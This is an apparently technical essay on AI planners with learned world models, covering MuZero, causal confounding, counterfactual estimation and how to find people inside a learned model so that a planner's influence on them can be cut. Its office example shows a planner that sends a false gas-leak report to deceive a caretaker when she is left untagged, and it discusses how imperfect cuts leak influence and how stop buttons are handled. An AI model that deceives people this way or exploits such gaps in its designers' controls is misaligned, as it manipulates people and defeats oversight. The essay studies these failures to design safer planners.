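Zholus and colleagues gave their planner only the final picture. In 30 attempts at each task, their largest model grasped the object 67% of the time, held it in the air 50% of the time, and got it to its target 27% of the time. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, scored 30%, 2% and 17% on the same tasks. They also tried π0.5, a network that turns written instructions directly into movements, which scored 5%, 0% and 53%. They caution against comparing the two systems directly because the systems were trained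 differently and received their goals in different forms.

Planning further ahead is harder because errors carry over from each prediction to the next. In a simulated kitchen, Zholus and colleagues put an appliance between the gripper and its target, so the arm had to go around it. When they trained the predictors to look two steps ahead, smaller models often beat larger ones. With ten steps, results improved predictably with computing power, but the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance when models had fewer than 300 million parameters. For now, the short horizon limits influence on people, since five gripper movements give little opportunity to change anyone's mind.

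Changing the network can make a large difference even if the planner stays the same. *D-JEPA* (2026) kept the V-JEPA 2 planner but adapted the world model to the choices it informs. Success on two physical-robot tasks rose from 64% to 81%. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), whose predictions have a separate part for each object, succeeded 86.1% of the time on four families of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success rate to 58.3%. Having a separate part for each object might also make it easier to aim a cut at a particular person, but neither system was built for that.

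### Tree search

In a game, the planner has a limited list of moves at each turn. It can therefore build a tree in which the root is the present position, each branch is a move, and each further node is the position that follows. It does this in many passes, each with four steps:

1. *Selection.* The planner starts at the root and follows one move after another. It favours moves that have done well so far, moves that the policy prior rates highly, and moves it has rarely tried.
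2. *Expansion.* When it comes to an untried move, it works out the resulting position and adds it to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* The value function estimates how well the game will go from there.
4. *Backup.* The planner works this estimate, and any rewards collected on the way, into the running average for every move it followed.

Suppose that in a puzzle, move A has averaged 0.5 over three passes and move B has scored 0.4 on its only pass. B has been tested less, so the planner tries it again. The network estimates the new position at 0.8, which raises B's average to 0.6, and the planner then tends to try B on later passes. When the passes run out, the planner chooses a move according to how many passes each one received.

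AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, runs this search on a world model made of program code. People supplied the rules of the game, and the network learned only the value function and policy prior. Its successor, MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns the world model as well. It uses three learned functions:

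s₀ = h(observations), (r, s′) = g(s, a), (p, v) = f(s).

The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Given a hidden state s and an action a, g predicts the reward r and the next hidden state s′. The function f gives the policy prior p and the value v.

In tree search, a cut belongs in the expansion step. Under LCDT, a chess program would cut the link from its own move to the opponent's reply, so it would assign the same probabilities to the opponent's replies whatever move it made. It would then leave its queen open to capture whenever it gave the capture a low probability. It might also predict a move by a piece it had just captured, the same contradiction as with the burnt kite. The program would play badly, but the cut would be easy to make because the opponent's turns are separate points in the tree, and a programmer could change the code that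 handles them. A cut would be just as easy to make in any world model that consists of readable code, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

MuZero's training does not require its hidden states to match the real position or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. In an Atari game, g has to account for the other characters as well as the scenery, and its output does not label either.

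### Training on the results of the search

A search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it looks ahead. AlphaZero and MuZero use this to improve the network. The program plays a game, running a new search at every turn, and stores what happened. Training then adjusts the policy prior towards the search's choices. If 600 of the search's 800 passes went to one move, training moves the prior probability of that move towards 75%. The value function learns from the final result in board games. In Atari, it learns from the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The improved network then guides the search in the next game.

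MuZero also learns to predict each reward. For a position at time t, its training loss is

loss = Σₖ [ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to 5 steps ahead. The three ℓ terms measure the errors in predicting the actual reward u, the value target z and the search's distribution over moves π. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. All three functions train together on this loss, so the world model learns whatever helps to predict these quantities.

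Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 passes per search in board games and 50 in Atari. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without knowing the rules. It beat the previous best system, which did no planning, in 42 of 57 Atari games. Its model of Go still worked in searches of 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than those in training, but in Atari the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 passes. It also played Atari well with a single pass, which means following the policy prior alone.

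The loop complicates the division between a fixed planner and a network that only predicts, because the network learns from the planner's choices. Removing the agent's influence from the search would affect the policy targets, but the value targets would still draw on real play, where that influence is intact.

| Part | Robot planners | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |
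| What follows an action | Learned | Hand-written rules | Learned |
| Which actions to try first | Random draws around the old plan | Learned policy prior | Learned policy prior |
| Score of an outcome | Hand-written distance between learned features | Rules for a finished game, learned value otherwise | Learned reward and value |
| Place for a cut | Every predicted step | Code for the next position | The function g |

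### Language models and world models

A language model can also serve as the world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that searches over the futures a language model predicts, and the survey by Chu and colleagues includes text-based simulators of websites and social settings. A planner might use such a model to predict what would follow from each of three draft emails to a customer. To leave its influence on the customer out of its choice, the planner would have to replace her predicted reaction with a fixed one. But the model might predict that she places a large order and the warehouse runs out of stock. The planner would then have to separate her decision from its consequences before it could replace the decision.

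Qian and colleagues tested a looser arrangement, in which the language model decides when to consult a world model. They gave nine models that handle text and images four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a way through a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The world model was a copy of the task environment itself, so prediction errors could not explain poor results. Even so, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models. It stayed the same for one and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

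GPT-5 consulted the copy in only 21% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in nearly all cases, and its success fell the most. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average results got even worse. Models often replanned repeatedly without making progress, or stuck to a wrong first guess after a simulation had contradicted it.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, and Qian and colleagues did not run a fixed planner on the same tasks for comparison. Still, these failures come from decisions that a fixed planner does not make, because its code determines when to query the model and how to use the answer. This difference affects safety as well as performance, because a language model that treats the world model as optional can fall back on its own knowledge of how people react, which a cut in the world model would not remove.

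## Predicting the effect of an action the planner sets

A cut fixes one term in the planner's score. The network supplies the other terms, and the planner uses each of them as the answer to an interventional query, which concerns what would happen if the planner set the action. The first section's recommender went wrong because its network estimated the answer to an observational query, which concerns what tends to happen when the action appears in the data. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the network's prediction already summarized its data accurately.

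### Two bears in a forest

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mistake with a small game. An agent visits a forest, where it meets a teddy bear half the time and a grizzly bear the other half. It can hug the bear or run away. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running earns nothing. In a second version of the game, the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed 0.6. This is its best option, because even if it hugged every teddy and ran from every grizzly, it would average only 0.5 in the forest.

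Suppose an agent used to hug 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies it met, and a network learns from this record. The network predicts the reward from a list of actions, such as "visit, then hug", without receiving the type of bear as input. Rezende and colleagues call this a *partial model* because it leaves out some of what the agent observed. Designers use partial models to avoid predicting a whole image at every step. MuZero uses a partial model, so its predictions too can be wrong for policies unlike those that produced its data.

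Teddies make up (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90% of the recorded hugs. The average reward for a hug in the record is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, and a network that fits the record perfectly will predict 0.85 for "visit, then hug". The planner compares this with 0.6 and leaves home. But if the agent goes to the forest and hugs whatever it meets, it will average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

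To get both figures from formulas, let b be the bear, a the action taken on meeting it, R(b, a) the average reward, and π(a | b) the behaviour policy. Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an action given the bear into the chance of a bear given the action, yields the observational answer:

E[r | a] = Σ_b [P(b) π(a | b) / Σ_b′ P(b′) π(a | b′)] R(b, a).

The part in square brackets is each bear's share of the recorded cases of action a. It contains π, so the prediction depends on how the agent used to behave.

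The interventional answer follows from a general rule, which Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, set out in their survey. Write the probability of everything that happens as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Here the product is P(b) π(a | b) P(r | b, a). If something outside the system sets the action, the bear no longer affects it, so delete the factor π(a | b). Averaging over what remains gives

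E[r | do(a)] = Σ_b P(b) R(b, a).

For a hug, the first formula gives 0.85 and the second 0.25. If the agent had chosen without regard to the bear, π would cancel and the two would agree. Random behaviour would therefore solve the problem, but Rezende and colleagues point out that in a complex environment a random agent needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations.

Competent behaviour makes the prediction worse. If the agent had hugged every teddy and no grizzlies, every hug in the record would have earned 1. If it had hugged 10% of the teddies and 90% of the grizzlies, the prediction would be −0.35, which is too low. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern across 500 randomly generated behaviour policies. They also trained agents entirely inside learned models of the game, using data in which the old policy acted correctly in the forest 90% of the time. With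 the ordinary partial model, the agent's predicted reward was above 0.6 and its actual reward was lower. With a corrected model, both were 0.6.

### Recording the intended action

The correction is called *backdoor adjustment*. Let u be what the agent observed, x its action and y the outcome. The difficulty is that u affects both x and y, which makes it a *confounder*. Suppose the record also contains a variable z that carries all of u's effect on the action. The product is then P(u) P(z | u) P(x | z) P(y | x, u), and setting x from outside deletes P(x | z). Summing the rest over u gives

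Σ_u P(u) P(z | u) P(y | x, u) = P(z) Σ_u P(u | z) P(y | x, u) = P(z) P(y | x, z).

The last step holds because, once z is known, the action carries no further information about u. Summing over z gives the formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z).

The record can supply everything on the right, as long as each action sometimes occurred with each value of z.

A designer who built the agent can record any quantity computed between its observation and its action. One choice for z is the action the agent intended before random exploration occasionally changed it. Suppose the 90% and 10% above describe intentions. The agent then intends to hug half the time, and its intended hugs average 0.85. When it intended to run but hugged at random, the bear was a teddy only 10% of the time, so those hugs average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Weighting the two averages equally gives the correct value,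 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25.

The planner can also make its action depend on the intention. If it hugs when the old policy would have hugged and runs otherwise, the forest is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, so the agent still stays at home.

Rezende and colleagues tried the correction in a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right. The ordinary partial model predicted food too often, while the corrected one predicted it about half the time, as it should. The correction adds little computation, since the model predicts only one small extra quantity per step. However, it limits which plans the model can evaluate. A plan may depend on the starting situation, the earlier actions and z, but if it responds to anything else, the designer has to collect new data and retrain. The correction covers only changes in how the agent acts, so changes to the environment can still make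 the model wrong.

### When the model sees what the chooser saw

A model that predicts every observation in turn does not need the correction. In the forest, it would predict an even chance of each bear, then the reward for hugging that bear. Its answer would be 0.25 regardless of the agent's past habits. Rezende and colleagues prove this in general, assuming perfect training and a model that receives all earlier observations and actions. A confounder here is any information that the behaviour policy used but the model lacks, and there is none in this case because the model receives everything the policy used.

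The robot planners of the previous section come close to this because they predict a whole grid of features at each step. But they are safe only if the grid captures everything that influenced whoever was controlling the arm.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states the condition that the recorded action must depend only on what the model receives, plus randomness unrelated to the outcome. An autopilot that steers by the same camera images the model receives meets this condition, but a skipper who steers against a current that only she can feel does not. If she corrects for the current perfectly, the boat in the record goes straight whichever way she turns the rudder, and a model that is given only the boat and the rudder will learn that steering has no effect.

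Records of human behaviour contain many hidden causes of this kind. Rezende and colleagues note that a model of medical data could learn that leaving hospital makes patients healthier. The language model that predicts how customers will react to draft emails can make a similar mistake. Suppose a firm apologises only to customers who have shouted on the phone, and keeps no record of the calls. In the email data, apologies will come before cancellations, so a planner designed to keep customers will stop apologising. The intended-action repair is rarely available here, because nobody logged what the staff meant to write, and staff do not send the wrong email at random.

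Even without hidden causes, the record must include the actions whose effects the planner needs to predict. If a ship's autopilot never turns hard, its record provides no evidence about hard turns, no matter how many voyages it covers.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the mistake in which the model chooses the action itself. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a sequence model learns from recordings that omit the prize's location. When the model has to act, nothing it has learned favors either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In the recordings, the expert found a prize every time they opened box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

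Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. They also imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, treats its own statement as evidence about the menu, and soon repeats the claim after a customer corrects it.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything that comes from outside as observations. If θ is the location of the prize and o is what the box turned out to contain, the two ways of updating are

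P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The second update omits P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have chosen this action. The model still learns from its action's outcome, but not from the fact that it took the action. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn either update, depending on whether the error signals in training are factual or counterfactual.

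A fixed planner avoids only part of the problem. It chooses the action and gives it to the network as an input, so it doesn't have to update its beliefs about the boxes after choosing. But if the network learned only from the expert's recordings, the network will still predict a prize for either box.

Some systems work in the opposite direction, starting from success and predicting which actions usually accompany it. Ortega and colleagues argue that this also fails in general, because treating a chosen goal as an observation gives the system false information about hidden facts. In the forest example, every recorded episode with a reward of 1 contains a visit and a hug. A system that predicts actions from a reward of 1 will therefore go to the forest, as if it could choose the bear.

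### What observational data leave open

In a second version of the story, the expert points to a box first, and a host then always puts the prize in that box. The recordings would look the same, but opening box 1 would now guarantee a prize. The same data are therefore compatible with both answers, 1/2 and 1, and fitting the data more closely cannot decide between them. As Ortega and colleagues stress, the right answer depends on whether the prize's location influences the choice or the other way round.

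This ambiguity is very general. Researchers sort questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Observational queries belong to the first level and interventional queries to the second. The third contains *counterfactual queries*, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, first-level data do not determine the answers at the second and third levels. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises this result, known as the causal hierarchy theorem.

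*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the gap for one constructed family of systems. A description of fixed length can be enough to answer the observational questions, but the information needed to answer the interventional ones grows with the square of the system's size, even with unlimited observational data. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary data.

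Interventional questions can still be answered under the theorem. In the forest, the record was enough to answer them once it included the intended action and the designer knew how the agent worked, though that knowledge of the graph had to come from outside the data.

Richens and Everitt (2024) reach a seemingly contrary conclusion in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices by mixing interventions in varying proportions and finding the proportions at which the agent's best choice switches. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, these switching points determine both the causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction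 is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find near-optimal policies.

The two results are compatible because the second assumes that the agent chooses well under many interventions, which is much more than a good fit to one dataset. Those choices already contain information about interventions, which the agent must have got from varied experience or built-in assumptions.

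The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. This excludes the planner's own choices but can include a network's forecasts, if they do not change the events they predict. This suggests testing the network on data in which something other than the old policy, such as a random rule, chose the actions, because a held-out part of the original record would still reflect how that policy chose actions. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an optimal myopic agent need not learn how its actions change the situation, so good short-term choices are poor evidence of a sound world model.

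### The query behind a cut

A cut describes a world that never occurs in the data. Real readers' moods respond to what they read, and the planner needs to know how many clicks each article would bring if they did not. Rezende and colleagues define an intervention as the replacement of one or more factors in the product of probabilities. By this definition, a cut is an intervention too. With h for the reader's mood and Q for the fixed distribution, the planner needs

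Σ_h Q(h) P(y | s, do(a), do(h)).

The recommender's original formula had h where this one has do(h). Using h is harmless only if no hidden cause affects both mood and clicks. Suppose half the readers are placid and will click 9 times tomorrow, and the other half are excitable and will click 5 times. Neither the article nor mood affects tomorrow's clicks. The sober article agitates a random 20% of readers, while the inflammatory one agitates all the excitable readers and none of the placid ones. The network's input includes mood but not temperament.

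The network predicts 7 clicks after the sober article, whatever the reader's mood. After the inflammatory article, it predicts 9 for a calm reader, who must be placid, and 5 for an agitated one. With the chance of agitation fixed at 20%, the sober article scores 7, which is correct, and the inflammatory one scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, when it should also score 7.

This is a leak, because the inflammatory article gains 1.2 clicks purely by agitating readers, an effect the cut was meant to remove. It would happen even if the data came from an experiment that assigned articles at random, because randomization removes hidden causes of which article a reader sees, but not hidden causes of the reader's mood. Recording temperament would help, but the data would still contain no excitable readers who stayed calm after the inflammatory article.

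Mistakes in the fixed distribution are less serious because, as with LCDT's prior, they can change the planner's choice only when mood matters more after one article than after another.

A planner usually doesn't need the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, counterfactuals, because it chooses an action before the outcome has happened. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional queries typically look forward, while counterfactual queries look back at events that have already happened. Despite its name, Holtman's counterfactual planning also simulates forward, in a deliberately altered model.

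Path-specific objectives can require more information. They score a candidate article using the mood this particular reader would have had after the default article, together with the clicks she would give after the candidate. Nobody can observe both, because she reads only one of the articles. If a hidden trait affects both her mood and her clicks, even perfect knowledge of how readers respond on average to each article may not determine the score.

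*Counterfactual World Models* gives an example of this limit. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first action produces U. The second produces U under one mechanism and 1 − U under another. Both actions produce the same spread of numbers under either mechanism, so a designer cannot identify the mechanism by trying the actions separately. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 under one mechanism and 0.1 under the other. A designer can avoid the difficulty by drawing the mood from a fixed distribution, as LCDT does with other agents' decisions, but the score then doesn't reflect how this reader differs from others.

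### Estimating what would have happened

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot answer such questions on its own, however large it is or however much data it has. It then shows how to get good estimates for many physical systems. Suppose a hidden current pushes a boat. The world model does not know the current, so it predicts the average result over all the currents the boat might meet. After one heading has been tried, the method estimates the result of another by

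ẑ(a′) = z + μ(a′) − μ(a),

where z is the observed result, a the heading taken, a′ the alternative, and μ the model's prediction. Say the model predicted 10 metres of progress for the heading the boat took and 6 for the alternative, but the boat made only 8. The current apparently cost it 2 metres, so the estimate for the alternative is 4.

The method worked well on rendered simulations with image encoders that had not been specially trained for it. On four simulators, the ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variation in what would really have happened, and 86–96% with the correction. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the corrected figure was 90–94%, but the world model needed sixteen times as much data. A planner then used the estimates to find actions that would have reached the goal in past events, and succeeded in 35–69% of them. A planner that had a perfect simulator but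 did not use the observed outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

The method assumes that the disturbance adds its own force. It fails when the disturbance changes how strongly the action works, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the commanded power. In two simulations of this kind of fault, the method's squared error was about twice that of an ideal forecast that ignored the observed outcome. Human reactions often vary in the same way. An irritable reader may react far more strongly than a calm reader to the inflammatory article but no differently to the sober one, so her reaction to one article would be a poor guide to her reaction to the other.

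The evaluated actions in the experiments were also chosen at random, independently of the disturbance, so the method was not tested on data from a skipper who feels the current. *Counterfactual World Models* warns that the recorded data cannot rule out such hidden causes.

### Training on actions nobody took

Missing actions are easier to deal with, at least in a simulator. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) studied a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The basic training data were 206 human-style demonstrations, so they included only actions a demonstrator chose. For comparison, Pandya returned to every fourth recorded state, added random noise to the next eight actions, and simulated the results, producing 6,013 extra branches. Both cases used the same planner, which compared 256 plans of 12 steps each and carried out the first action of the best one.

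On recorded actions, the two world models predicted about equally well. On random actions, the model trained only on demonstrations did slightly worse than a forecast that the agent would do nothing. Adding the branches to its training data cut its error in predicting the block by roughly two-thirds. The usual check, accuracy on held-out demonstrations, would not have revealed this difference.

| Result, averaged over 15 training runs | Demonstrations only | With branches |
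|---|---|---|
| Average best overlap of block and target | 43.8% | 78.4% |
| Episodes with more than 95% overlap | 1.8% | 32.8% |
| Correlation between predicted and true ranking of plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Extra cost of the chosen plan over the best available | 7.56 | 2.77 |

The overlap figures come from a search that started each time from a plan suggested by an imitation network. Without the branches, the search achieved less overlap than the 72.1% from following the imitation network directly. Even with the branches, the planner's average overlap only matched the 78.3% of a network trained purely to imitate, although the planner completed the task more often.

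With branch training, the planner also still overestimated its progress, predicting 10.9 pixels for its chosen plans when they made 1.2. A search that picks the best of 256 predictions tends to pick plans whose progress was overpredicted. When Pandya replaced the learned scores with exact ones from the simulator but kept the learned suggestions, overlap rose by a further 12.2 percentage points. Using exact states to generate the suggestions brought no detectable gain.

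Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, studied models that predict plausible images but don't clearly distinguish the effects of different actions. If an object is out of sight, a push that moves it and a push that misses can produce nearly identical images. In the extreme case, a model's predictions would not depend on the supplied action at all. During training, Zhou and Zhang sampled 64 action sequences from each situation, labelled the outcomes, and penalised the model for giving similar internal predictions to sequences with different outcomes.

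The model succeeded 74.6% of the time at pushing a hidden object and 78.9% of the time in a maze of similar-looking corridors, compared with 65.1% and 67.3% for the strongest of five other models. In a kitchen task, the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan with a high predicted value and a low real one fell from 18.4% to 9.7%. The most useful training examples were pairs of futures that looked alike but had different outcomes. Without them, success fell to 67.5% at pushing and 69.1% in the maze. The other models did not receive the training labels, which came from the simulator's hidden state, so part of the improvement may come from this extra information.

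Both studies depended on running many different actions from the same simulated state. Nobody can return a person to the same state and try 64 different messages on her. A designer who wants interventional data about people has to vary what they receive, partly at random, and so exert some of the influence the planner is supposed to ignore.

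## Finding people and other agents inside a learned model

The recommender's planner could cut the link from article to mood because someone had already made mood a separate variable. LCDT, which cuts an agent's influence on all other decisions, also needs a causal graph whose decision nodes are already tagged. A trained network has no such tags, and *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that the rule loses all its guarantees without them.

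Suppose a network describes a corridor with two numbers. Let c be 1 if a trolley is blocking the door and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if a guard has decided to open the door and 0 if not. Training rewards only accurate prediction, so the network might just as well store

z₁ = c + m and z₂ = c − m.

Later layers can recover c as (z₁ + z₂)/2 and m as (z₁ − z₂)/2, but neither stored number represents the guard by itself. If a programmer freezes z₂ at 0 to hold her decision constant, an action that would change her mind still shifts m by half as much as before, and now shifts the predicted trolley by the same amount. A real network's hidden state may have thousands of numbers that mix furniture, machines and people like this. Even graphs drawn by hand often have the problem, as Holtman pointed out in a comment on LCDT, because a single node may cover the vases, the conveyor belts and the people.

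### Two tagging errors

For example, a planner might run an office building where a day's heating costs 3. It can open the blinds at a cost of 1, and the sunshine will make the thermostat turn the heating off. It can also send a false report of a gas leak at a cost of 0.5, and the caretaker will turn the heating off. If the planner's designer tags the thermostat or the caretaker as an agent, the planner assumes that the tagged one will leave the heating on whatever the planner does.

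| Tagged as agents | Score for blinds | Score for false report | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker only | 2 | −0.5 | Open the blinds |
| Neither | 2 | 2.5 | Send the false report |
| Thermostat only | −1 | 2.5 | Send the false report |
| Both | −1 | −0.5 | Do nothing |

Failing to identify the caretaker as an agent is the dangerous error. A world model might represent her as sound reaching an ear, signals passing along nerves and a hand moving a switch. No single part of that chain is an agent, so LCDT cuts nothing, and the planner is free to deceive her. Tagging the thermostat as an agent is only wasteful, because the planner leaves the blinds shut and gives up a saving of 2 a day. Accurate prediction doesn't prevent either error, because the model can correctly predict what both the caretaker and the thermostat will do without representing any difference in kind between them.

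Holtman thought that imperfect tagging would still suppress some forms of manipulation. That seems right where the routes that tagging misses are hard to use or unreliable. But a planner picks the highest-scoring plan it can find, so a single easy route through an untagged person may be enough for manipulation to continue.

### Drawing the large structure by hand

Holtman's own agents do not require a search for nodes. A programmer draws the situation, action and reward at each time step, with the arrows between them, and the learning system fills in only what happens inside each situation. The programmer can make the stop button ineffective in the planning world by editing the hand-drawn part, without looking inside the learned part. One reader had worried that a learned model might represent being switched off in four unconnected places, or reconstruct that representation after someone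 deleted it.

This works for a stop button because the designers built the machinery that obeys it. The caretaker is not part of that machinery and is represented somewhere inside the learned situation, along with the radiators. The designers could add a node for her decision, train the network to predict that decision from recorded examples, and feed it back in when predicting what happens next. The recommender handles mood this way. But someone has to foresee whose decisions will matter and record them, and the hand-drawn arrows must connect to the right things inside the learned part. Holtman treats a wrong connection as a failure of *symbol grounding*.

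### Recovering separate factors from data

Holtman also suggested splitting a crowded node so that people have their own node. *Causal representation learning* is an attempt to do this automatically by recovering hidden causal variables from images, sensor readings or text. Its central question is *identifiability*. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) calls a representation identifiable if the observed data could have come from only one set of hidden variables and causal relations, apart from stated ambiguities. In the corridor, c and m predict exactly as well as z₁ and z₂, so prediction alone does not identify the guard.

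Interventions can make it possible to identify hidden variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that two paired *perfect interventions* on each hidden variable are enough to recover them all, though in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. A perfect intervention sets a variable without regard to its usual causes, and the result holds even if nobody knows which variable each pair affected. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) assumes linear relations between the hidden variables and also recovers them up to order and scale, with a weaker guarantee if the interventions are imperfect. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the whole causal graph from more general changes between environments, but each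 variable may come out mixed with some of its direct causes. A recovered "caretaker" might then be partly "gas report", and a cut aimed at her would also damage predictions of the report's other effects.

These theorems leave much of the tagging problem unsolved. The variables come in an unknown order and without names, so someone still has to work out which of them represents a person. A perfect intervention on a person's decision would mean overriding that decision, which is possible in a simulator but rarely elsewhere. Natural variation is a weaker substitute. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that changes across environments can identify the hidden variables only if the model restricts what may change.

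Methods backed by these proofs have worked less well in practice. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a tunnel containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarizers, a camera and some light sensors. They set the lamp's three colours and the two polarizer angles themselves, so they knew the five factors each method should find. The method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations* received 60,000 images. On simulated images, its factors had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true ones, but on real images the correlation was 0.285 and each of five runs produced a very different graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same image.

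Another method found the lamp's colours but not the polarizer angles, even though one of its inputs was almost a direct readout of an angle. The remaining method failed on both real and simulated data. But an ordinary network trained on labelled examples reliably recovered all five factors, so the images contained the information and the difficulty was in separating it without labels. It can also be hard to tell whether a method has worked. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every metric it examined for judging such recovery fails in at least one common evaluation setting.

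### Teaching the human habit

Labels could come from people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The LCDT post suggests training a system to imitate how humans use this stance. It also suggests that large language models may tag agents by default, because so much of the text they learn to predict is about agents. People tend to see agents where there are none, so a system that copied them would mostly make the wasteful error of labelling non-agents as agents and would rarely make the dangerous error of missing a real one.

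Such a system would tag the caretaker, but the tag would not show which of the network's numbers encode the prediction of what she will do. A commenter on LCDT thought that the model of a particular person might be mostly a general model of humans, with that person's details fed into it. The general part could be spread across the network, and editing it would change the predictions about everybody in the building.

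### An experimental test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of agents that does not depend on human judgement: systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as any valve, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

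Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone swaps the cheese's two chances and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left. The test detects this adaptation as follows.

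1. The experimenter lists the variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the likely place of the cheese.
2. The experimenter takes two items from the combined list, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow. This is repeated for every pair.
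3. For each arrow between mechanisms, the experimenter asks whether the response is for the sake of something further on. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position stops mattering, it ignores the ice. It still adapts to the cheese's location when nothing further depends on the cheese, but stops if its choice no longer moves it.
4. An arrow that passes both checks in step 3 runs from something the agent values to something it decides. Here it runs from the cheese to the mouse's choice, so the choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal.

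In the office, the experimenter would rewire the switch so that "off" turned the heating up. The caretaker would change her habits once she found out, but the thermostat would behave as before, so the test correctly identifies only the caretaker as an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent, since they would have built it differently for a different heater. For the same reason, they count the process that trains a network as an agent but generally not the finished network, whose policy no longer adapts.

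The test provably finds the right graph under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties between equally good rules consistently. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their effects. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own goals, and separate agents must not share a goal. In a game where a robot helps a human and shares the human's goal, the test merges them into one agent. People do not respond optimally to every change, so the proof does not cover the caretaker, although the test might still work on her.

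*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the verdict can depend on whether the experimenter draws the mechanisms as separate variables, even when the two causal models are essentially the same. It also prefers a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer.

Step 2 requires too many comparisons to be practical for a large network. With n variables that each have two settings, it may take as many as n(n − 1) × 2^(n−2) comparisons. That is 480 for the mouse's six variables and about 430 trillion for twenty variables and their mechanisms. Each change of mechanism must also last long enough for any agent to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues mention faster procedures, but these usually require stronger assumptions.

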